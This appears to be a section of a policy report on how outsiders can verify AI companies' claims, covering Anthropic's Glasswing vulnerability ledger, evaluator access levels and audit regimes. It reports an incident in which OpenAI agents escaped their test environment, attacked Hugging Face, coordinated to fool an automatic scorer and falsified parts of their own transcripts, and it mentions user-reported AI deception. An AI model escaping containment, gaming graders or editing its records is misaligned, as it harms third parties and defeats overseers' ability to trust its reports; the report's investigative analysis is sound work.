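The firms' severity ratings in November matched the model's in 88% of 1,868 cases, about the same as in April. The firms agreed that 96% of the 1,430 findings the model rated high or critical were serious, compared with only 69% of the valid ones in May. But the November sample contains only findings that Anthropic had put on its disclosure list. Findings that the firms downgraded were probably less likely to reach the list, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

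*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings for findings that both the model and a maintainer had assessed by September. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to danger, but projects apply different rules and many findings have no maintainer rating.

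### The VulnCheck audit

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws and the attacks that use them. The company therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that a raw count of flaws is not enough. But his audit relies on public records, and he publishes his own list of the flaws credited to Anthropic.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) audits Anthropic's ledger, a public list with a hash for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. The audit counted 7,349 entries in November, of which Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates, withdrawn 419 and marked 217 as fixed. Removing the duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 entries. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) described these as validated, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check.

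Garrity called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". How bad the number looks depends on the denominator and on whether one uses the ledger's count of fixes or the dashboard's count of patches.

| Compared with | Total | 217 fixed in the ledger | 629 patched on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| All ledger entries | 7,349 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 4.1% | 11.9% |
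| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The top row shows how far repair has fallen behind discovery. It is very weak evidence of whether the findings are real, because a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The bottom row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded.

The difference between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 is harder to explain. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes details, so the ledger might not yet mark some recent patches as fixed. But most of the 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, when the ledger had 202, should have been marked as fixed by November. Garrity suspects that a bug leaves too many entries marked as disclosed rather than fixed. If he is right, his figure of only 15 more fixes between September and November is also too low. The dashboard's count rose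 by 208 over the same period.

In his other main count, Garrity found 442 CVEs, entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, that he could attribute to Anthropic. A CVE record usually appears together with a fix, so this count also suggests that the true number of fixes is well above 217. However, some of the 442 may come from Anthropic's other research. In April, VulnCheck had found 40 CVEs credited to the company's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

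The audit also seems to misread the duplicates, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic delayed. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates show that the model reported some real flaws more than once, not that it reported false ones. They make up 23% of the ledger, so the total of 37,966 is probably well above the number of distinct flaws.

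Of the findings that Anthropic had published in full by September, 18 already had a patch when the company reported them. In one case described by VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity concludes that "the danger narrative isn't adding up", but two is not unusually low. In data that Thomas Mosk collected for the study discussed below, attackers used about 1% of all published flaws within two or three months. At that rate, attackers would be expected to use about four of the 442, and there is about an 18% chance that they would use two or fewer. Many of the 442 had also been public only briefly. Anthropic's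 warning was also about attackers who had a model like Mythos Preview, and as far as anyone knows, these attackers did not.

### Why few fixes need not mean few real flaws

A low number of fixes can mean that most reports are wrong or that maintainers are overwhelmed. Maintainers had made about 629 patches by November, which would cover about 13% of the real flaws if 94% of the 5,087 reports were valid, but nearly all of them if only 13% were valid.

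There is good evidence that the capacity to patch flaws matters. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with the less capable Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. The comparison is rough because the flaws and software were different, but a company's paid engineers can fix its own code without waiting for a volunteer.

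*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws across 281 projects in May. The ledger had about 2,300 by early September and 5,087 by November. Between September and November, patches rose by about half while reports more than doubled, so the share patched fell from about 18% to 12%. Maintainers had probably not had long to deal with many of the newer reports.

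Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. At that time, many reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually give maintainers before publishing, but this is now a weaker excuse for withholding details. Anthropic has published details of some older findings, which outsiders can check against the hashes, but it has not yet disclosed most of the findings in the ledger.

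Anthropic's own reviewers are another bottleneck. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets open-source projects request scans and judge the findings themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. In November it cut its count of direct reports to 3,225, after finding that many were duplicates and withdrawing others. So these maintainers apparently received many reports of the same bugs.

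Money may help. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to patch flaws and automate the work. But model credits do not directly provide the human attention a patch needs before a maintainer accepts it.

The ledger also omits most of what Glasswing was meant to do. It covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned, but not the software that partners scanned themselves, in which they reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these among 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the reported flaws, so VulnCheck's audit can neither confirm nor refute the partners' claims.

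### Mozilla and curl

According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That is also more than VulnCheck found marked as fixed in the whole ledger. The tenfold increase may partly reflect a more thorough search, but the repairs are strong evidence that the flaws were worth fixing, because a repair, unlike a contractor's verdict, takes up the software owner's time.

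Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Its first examination of curl's code produced five supposed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues found that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but minor vulnerability.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a colleague enrolled curl in OSS Scanner in late October and that the first message arrived on 5 November. Anthropic sent 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published when VulnCheck wrote its audit, the maintainers had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine. The six confirmed reports are 24% of the 25 decided (exact 95% interval 9% to 45%), far below Anthropic's 94.2%.

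The two rates measure different things. The firms reviewing Anthropic's findings checked whether each bug was real, and would count one outside a project's security rules. Stenberg's team decided whether to treat each bug as a vulnerability. The firms also reviewed findings that Anthropic had selected, while OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review. Stenberg did not know which model had produced the findings he received, and curl is a single, carefully examined project. Still, a maintainer who gets unchecked reports should not expect 94% of them to be useful.

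Curl's experience with AI in general was better. According to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026), worthless AI-written reports had once overwhelmed Stenberg, but by May almost all the security reports he received were legitimate. They kept coming at the same pace, so he had no less work. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced an early release to fix 22 flaws, one of them significant. The single minor finding in May therefore did not mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

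### Firms with access and firms without it

Individual projects cannot show whether access to Mythos Preview made a difference overall, because a firm might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway. In a preprint published in November, Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 firms that had early access with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had barred from its models since September 2025. Adding nine Russian firms, which also had no access, barely changed the result.

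His method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much the firms with access changed and subtracts how much the others changed:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A is the outcome for firms with access, C is the outcome for the comparison firms, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after the launch. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, such as size, and anything that affected both groups equally. The remainder is the effect of access only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

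Mosk compared percentage growth by taking logarithms of the monthly number of published flaws. He estimated an effect of 0.784, which implies that firms with access published about 120% more flaws than if they had followed the Chinese trend (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). His standard error gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 228%. High-impact flaws rose more, by about 150%, so the increase was not mainly in trivial bugs.

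Anthropic chose large American companies whose software many others depend on, rather than selecting firms at random, and such companies might have adopted other AI tools at the same time. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before early access began, and a test with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect. These results make the comparison more believable, but they cannot rule out another cause that appeared in spring 2026.

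Chinese firms also face different disclosure rules. They must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may publish or share abroad. These rules would not bias the estimate if they stayed the same, because they would affect the Chinese firms both before and after the launch. A stricter rule introduced in April 2026 would bias it by making the firms with access look more productive by comparison. Mosk found no change in the law, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch.

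He also compared the Glasswing partners with 26 large firms outside China, which resemble them more closely. The estimated increase was then only about 40%, and less certain. This is partly because he had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations. The effect in the main comparison was also modest in the first two months and grew later. But that later growth is measured against Chinese firms, which could not use the other American models that improved in those months.

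Another reason for caution is that reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled. Something else must therefore have contributed, perhaps publicly available AI models or greater interest in finding bugs. The best evidence that Mythos Preview itself helped is the rise in flaws found by the firms' own teams, which published about 32 a month per firm after gaining access, up from about four. That rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a more generous count.

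Among flaws that became public, firms fixed those reported by outsiders no more slowly than before. Some established researchers moved on to other companies' code, which may have spread the benefit. But Mosk cannot see flaws that firms have found and not yet disclosed, or whether users installed the patches.

The study's most reassuring figure is the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, which fell by about two thirds of its earlier level, relative to Chinese firms. However, the number exploited did not detectably change. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 377 flaws a month, of which attackers used about 6.5 within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms publish 120% more flaws and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 0.8% without any attacks being prevented. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the decline as "suggestive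 rather than established".

If defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days exploited in the partners' products should eventually fall. Mosk did not find a fall, but only about four are exploited a month, and before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used by September. His data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate change in either direction. The study therefore supports the claim that access helped defenders find and publish more flaws, but does not yet show that they suffer fewer attacks.

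### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Patches show that the model finds real flaws, and maintainers' severity ratings help to show how much those flaws matter. Mosk's study concerns what defenders gained from access. Anthropic's warning, however, was mainly about what attackers would have done if they had had the model too. Nobody can observe that directly, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

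The restriction might have prevented harm in two ways. It kept the model from most attackers, and it gave defenders time to repair flaws. If H is the harm that an open release would have caused and p is the proportion prevented by the restriction, then the harm people observe is

observed harm = H(1 − p).

Low observed harm may mean that the potential harm (H) was small all along, or that it was large and nearly all of it was prevented (p close to 1). It therefore cannot settle whether the warnings were hype, as a critic could claim, or prevention succeeded, as Anthropic could claim.

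Bayes' rule can show how much a period without a major attack should count against a warning. Suppose a reader thinks the warning is equally likely to be justified or exaggerated. With the model restricted, the chance of seeing no major attack might be 85% if the warning was justified and 98% if it was exaggerated. A quiet period should then lower the reader's probability that the warning was justified only from 50% to 46%. After an open release, the chance of a quiet period might be 30% if the warning was justified and still 98% if it was exaggerated, so the same quiet would lower the probability to 23%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the uneventful release of GPT-2 was a better test of OpenAI's fears than uneventful months without a release of Mythos Preview are of the warnings about that model.

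In April, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, a somewhat less capable competitor to Anthropic's model, with restrictions on dangerous cyber uses. Mosk found no large increase in successful attacks on the partners' products by September. This is some evidence against predictions that any public model near that level would cause immediate disaster, but not against Anthropic's narrower concern about a stronger model without adequate safeguards.

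A better test will come when open-weight models reach the ability Mythos Preview had in April, because nobody can reliably keep filters on them. But defenders will have had months to repair their software by then, so a low number of attacks would not show what an open release in April would have done. Many attacks on old, unpatched flaws would be more informative, especially if the flaws matched hashes Anthropic had already published. Such attacks would show that attackers wanted the same flaws the model had found, but not that they would have found them in April.

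### Misbehaviour reported by users

Researchers have turned to users' reports to study how often models deceive people or ignore instructions in ordinary use, because software records cannot show this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases of apparent misbehaviour by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It drew them from posts on the social network X, where people share conversations with AI systems and describe what the systems did.

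This evidence has an advantage over the blackmail tests described earlier, because researchers did not write the situations in which the models misbehaved. A genuine case shows that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. But a post may leave out the instructions that produced the behaviour, a user may mistake an ordinary error for deception, and some posts may be jokes or fakes. Each case therefore needs checking, ideally against the full conversation.

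The collection cannot show how common misbehaviour is. The number of cases that researchers find in a month is roughly

cases = N × m × r

where N is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, m is the share in which a system misbehaves, and r is the chance that such a case reaches the researchers. That last chance depends on whether the user notices the misbehaviour and posts about it, and on whether the researchers' search picks up the post. If use doubles and r rises by half, the count triples while the models behave exactly as before.

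More people now let AI agents work on their computers, which gives the agents more opportunities to do something their users dislike. News about misbehaving models may also encourage users to look for examples and post them. An alarming test result could therefore lead to more reports that seem to confirm it, even if the models had not changed.

A rising count is better evidence of worsening behaviour if it grows much faster than the number of other posts about the same AI systems, including complaints about ordinary mistakes. That comparison is still imperfect, because a story about a deceptive model spreads more easily than one about a wrong date. Users also cannot report deception they never notice, so a model that became better at hiding its misconduct might produce fewer reports.

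Company records can provide the missing denominator. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its hacking incidents, although outsiders had to trust the company's search. Posts on X are easier for outsiders to inspect, but they come from an unknown and unrepresentative share of all use. Independent researchers could estimate m directly if they were given a random sample of real conversations, with users' privacy protected.

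## How outsiders can verify a reported result

How far outsiders can verify a result depends on what the publisher shares and what they have the resources to repeat. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and reported no other incident as severe as its four, but nobody outside the company could check this. Any specialist could check its claim about the FreeBSD flaw by reading the public code.

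### What each check can rule out

Reading the report takes very little effort, and it catches claims that the report's own numbers don't support, such as a precise success rate based on ten runs. But an internally consistent report can still be wrong or selective. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

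Transcripts record what a model wrote and did during a test. A reader can use them to check whether the model solved the task, cheated or misunderstood its instructions, and can catch many grading errors this way. However, the publisher chooses which transcripts to release, and a reader cannot see the rest.

Rerunning the same test on the same model can expose an invented score and, with enough runs, a lucky one, but it doesn't correct faults in the test. For example, anyone who reran AISI's Zero Energy test on the same network would have kept the router mistake that made the attack easier.

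If other people build their own test with a different method or model and get a similar result, a mistake in the original test becomes an unlikely explanation. If the results differ, researchers have to work out which change caused the difference, and they often can't.

An audit with access to non-public information can verify the most, because the auditor can ask for failed runs, unpublished tests and internal records. Only such an audit could confirm a statement like "we found no other incidents". But the auditor still relies partly on the company's records, and the public has to trust the auditor.

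Some claims can be verified without the strongest check. A specialist can confirm a bug in public code without an audit, but can't tell from rereading the code how many attempts a company made before it found the bug.

### Obstacles to checking

Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model they cannot use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face case, so even the company's own researchers could not use it. Outsiders also cannot check secret test items for mistakes. Publishing working attacks or dangerous biological methods would help people misuse them.

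Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects the material, but everyone else has to rely on those few people.

Cost limits some checks more than others. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, which a university could easily afford. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, and METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days of investigating the Hugging Face attack.

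Models also change after testing, as the April and May versions of Mythos Preview did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep access to the exact version they tested, even after the developer replaces it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from an error or a change in the model.

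### Publishing a hash before the finding

A hash lets someone commit to a finding without revealing it. Suppose a researcher writes "Program A, file B, line 40", computes the hash of that sentence and publishes only the hash. When she later publishes the sentence, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the hash she published. She cannot change 40 to 41 undetected, because even a tiny edit produces an unrelated hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

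But her sentence is short enough to guess. A rival who suspected the right file could hash the same sentence with every line number from 1 to 5,000 and see which hash matched. Adding enough detail or a long random number to the sentence before hashing it prevents this.

Anthropic's ledger uses a longer hash on a much longer document. According to Anthropic, the document includes the project, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can check whether the company has changed a rating since making the commitment. But Anthropic may leave out some of these details when it makes the commitment, so a matching hash may not cover all of them.

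The hash also does not prove when it was computed. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the hash or first listed it. To date the hash independently, an outsider needs a copy of the page saved at the time by someone other than Anthropic.

Someone could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. A forecaster who publishes one hash for "shares will rise" and another for "shares will fall" can always reveal a correct prediction. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so readers can count the entries that it withdraws or does not reveal. For example, they could see that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September, when VulnCheck counted them, to 1,654 in November. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date.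 They cannot tell whether the finding was false or Anthropic merely edited the document, which creates a new entry.

In April Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash in their report with the document behind it within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. The 135 days start only when Anthropic tells the maintainers, so a flaw it has not reported to them has no deadline. In June VulnCheck found that Anthropic had published details of 27 patched findings, while another ten had passed the usual 90-day limit without publication. The April promise allowed 45 more days, so those ten may not have been overdue. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw, the best-known finding.

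By 2 November Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 public CVE records, including the one for the FreeBSD flaw. Some flaws have two records, so these cover about 90 separate findings, or just over 1% of the 7,349 ledger entries. Readers can check more findings than this, because some have an advisory on the code-sharing site GitHub but no CVE record. Nobody appears to have published a count of successful matches, and it is unclear how many of April's 15 hashes Anthropic has replaced.

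Even a successful match does not show that the flaw is real or serious, which still takes a maintainer or another specialist to judge.

### Hardware that attests to a test

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a sealed area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. The chip can hash whatever it loads there and sign a statement about it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

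Suppose a company publishes the hash of an unreleased model, and an institute publishes the hash of a secret test. They load the model and the test into a chip's secure enclave, and the chip signs a statement that the model matching the company's hash solved 31 of the 100 tasks in the test matching the institute's hash. Outsiders can check which model and test produced the score, even though neither party saw what the other loaded.

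The statement does not show that customers use the same model, unless the company's service provides similar proof. It also does not show whether the company ran the test on 20 versions and published only one result. It is reliable only if the manufacturer has kept its keys safe and built a chip without exploitable flaws.

Above all, an enclave cannot show that the test was good. On the airline-booking benchmark that Caban describes, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. An enclave would have correctly certified that score even though the score was meaningless.

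Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Current enclave arrangements, for example, require all parties to be online at once. Tests like The Last Ones would be even harder to verify, because the proof would have to cover the simulated network as well as the model.

### Smaller models and the Mythos Preview findings

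Soon after Anthropic's April announcement, the security firm AISLE tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so it had an interest in showing that success doesn't depend on Anthropic's model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, reports that all eight models tested on the FreeBSD flaw detected it. The smallest of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

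Fort gave these models the function that contained the flaw instead of a whole program to search. For FreeBSD, he also explained that the function handled data from the network. Some prompts included hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps round to the start of its range. This tested whether the models could recognise a flaw in a short piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find one among many files.

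A model that calls everything faulty will always detect a real flaw. After a reader raised this point, Fort also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Only one of the seven recognised it as safe in all three runs. Three called it faulty every time, so their answers don't help establish whether this function is faulty.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model flags the faulty one along with half of the others. Someone then has to check about 5,000 functions. If the tester gives the model the faulty function at the start, the test doesn't include this work.

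Fort acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search before asking a model for a detailed judgement. Anthropic's method similarly ranked files and then used another copy of the model to filter the reports. AISLE later reported that a simple system had recovered one of the Mythos Preview findings without such steering. It also says that outsiders have validated more than 180 CVEs from its searches, in which Anthropic's models did not consistently do best. Those discoveries are better evidence that other systems can find new flaws than rediscovering a known one would be.

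The security company Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave models more of the search to do. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests in which five models each tried to find each flaw eight times with the whole file, then eight times with only the faulty function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 attempts with the whole file, and identified the nature of the flaw in all 24 attempts with the function alone.

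Semgrep's test did not match Anthropic's conditions either. It used a simple prompt, whereas Mythos Preview could run the program, test its guesses and try again. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to 37%. Mythos Preview needed about a thousand runs across many files, and Anthropic has not said how often the model would find the flaw if pointed to the right file. Without that figure, neither AISLE's test nor Semgrep's shows how much better Mythos Preview is.

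Another firm's results suggest that the set-up mattered at least as much as the model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws that were already public. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's attempts, although it had missed the flaw in all eight attempts with Semgrep's whole-file prompt.

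Schneier on Security went further in June, saying that Mythos Preview does not find flaws better than other models. These replications cannot support so broad a claim, because none of them ran Mythos Preview alongside the other models. They do weaken the suggestion that only a restricted model could recognise such flaws. They provide much less evidence about attacks, because Fort's models only described how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and nobody tested their plans.

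Outsiders may get a fairer test by waiting for open-weight models to catch up. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months and DeepSeek V4 by five, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025. The institute cautions that these lags don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview.

### What evaluators and auditors can see

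The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify what an evaluator should see in each case. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, one for each of these standards.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | Matching standard in the code |
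|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative |

Suppose a model gives a one-word dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An AL1 evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An AL2 evaluator can read the answer's probability directly. An AL3 evaluator can retrain the model to see whether it can do tasks it had refused. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, since evaluators could learn commercial secrets or ways around a model's safeguards.

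Outside evaluators need enough time with a model as well as access to it. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest period in their classification, more than 20 working days, gives evaluators time to design new tests and repair faulty ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how far an auditor's conclusions depend on the company's word. AAL-1 describes the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they examine the company more broadly and have access to more non-public information, which may include training methods, internal governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff.

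AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and decisions. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers.

The two scales measure different things, so an evaluator could have AL3 access to a model and still have to rely on the company's claim that customers use the same one. The two papers share two authors, so the scales are not entirely independent proposals. Many of the auditing paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business from compulsory audits.

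### Checking the Hugging Face account

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much access matters. During an internal cyber test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation.

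The advantage of Hugging Face's account over the other two is that it uses records OpenAI did not control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's, with specific code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to it, not how they planned the attack.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood see the agents' reasoning. It initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 80 transcripts, and later added about 200 more. To check whether these were enough, the investigators sampled messages the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcripts containing them. They found the sender's transcript for only three of 15 messages about the attack. This gives an exact 95% interval of 4% to 48% for the share of senders covered. OpenAI ran a larger check and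 estimated the share at roughly 30%.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen with a simple search that they could inspect. The investigators estimated that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. An outsider who received only the first selection could have read it accurately and still missed most of the event. The sampling test was valuable because it did not depend on OpenAI's assurance that the selection was complete.

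The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The investigators also found from the transcripts that the agents already knew how to produce the test answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking for the answers.

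The investigation also showed that transcripts can be unreliable evidence. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The cases METR found were obvious experiments, and it saw no sign of larger changes, but METR could not rule out that an agent had edited its record without leaving a trace.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. The agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. METR saw no clear case of deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed one. Also using a model from another developer would have given METR a useful comparison.

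METR still did not know why many agents had stopped early on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded what in training had caused the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model, although even AL1 access would normally allow this. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

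METR had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check it. In that report, OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so it provides no evidence for or against this claim. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

### Who controls the evaluators

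METR accepted computing credits but took no payment for its work. OpenAI still had considerable control over the investigation. It invited the investigators, supplied the data, chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others.

METR secured the right to describe the terms of the agreement and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. At the start of its report, METR states that OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those described in the text. This safeguard is useful because a company that wants to hide a major finding must either let people know that something is missing or persuade the investigators to mislead readers.

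An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent if it needs the company's permission for its next investigation. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Knowing this helps readers assess the report, but they cannot tell what METR would have written without that concern.

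A company that can choose among auditors may also look for a lenient one. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the company can consult all five and publish only a favourable verdict, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one approval to publish.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to prevent such shopping. They also want a body that can discipline the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. These rules would help, but the auditor would still depend on the company for income unless someone else paid.

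### Five ways to organise independent checking

The main proposals divide these powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The AI company | The company or the evaluator | The company can narrow or end their access |
| State-licensed verifiers | The AI company, from an approved list | The AI company | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |
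| Mandatory audits | The AI company, unless the law says otherwise | Usually the AI company | Audits may become a box-ticking exercise |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The AI company, through its premiums | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
| Public funding | The government | Taxpayers | Officials may have political aims or control publication |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and have continuing access to its models and staff. METR's six days at OpenAI were a brief version of this. Longer stays would help evaluators notice problems that a company did not think to mention. But evaluators may come to see their hosts as colleagues, and companies that propose this kind of oversight usually want to choose the evaluators themselves.

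California's SB 813 took the licensing approach, offering developers protection from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a state-approved private organisation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill failed this session, but Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that it had been signed. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

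Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster. AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. A licence limits this only if the state is willing to revoke it.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A legal duty prevents a company from skipping an audit when it expects bad news, so a missing audit is itself a warning sign. The company could still choose a lenient auditor, but a regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

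AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money and so has a reason to examine a developer carefully. But that incentive covers only the losses the insurer would have to pay for. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $100 billion, while the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, compared with $1 billion for society, so the insurer would spend far too little on preventing the disaster. Insurers also have little experience with such losses to help them set prices, and Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to buy enough cover.

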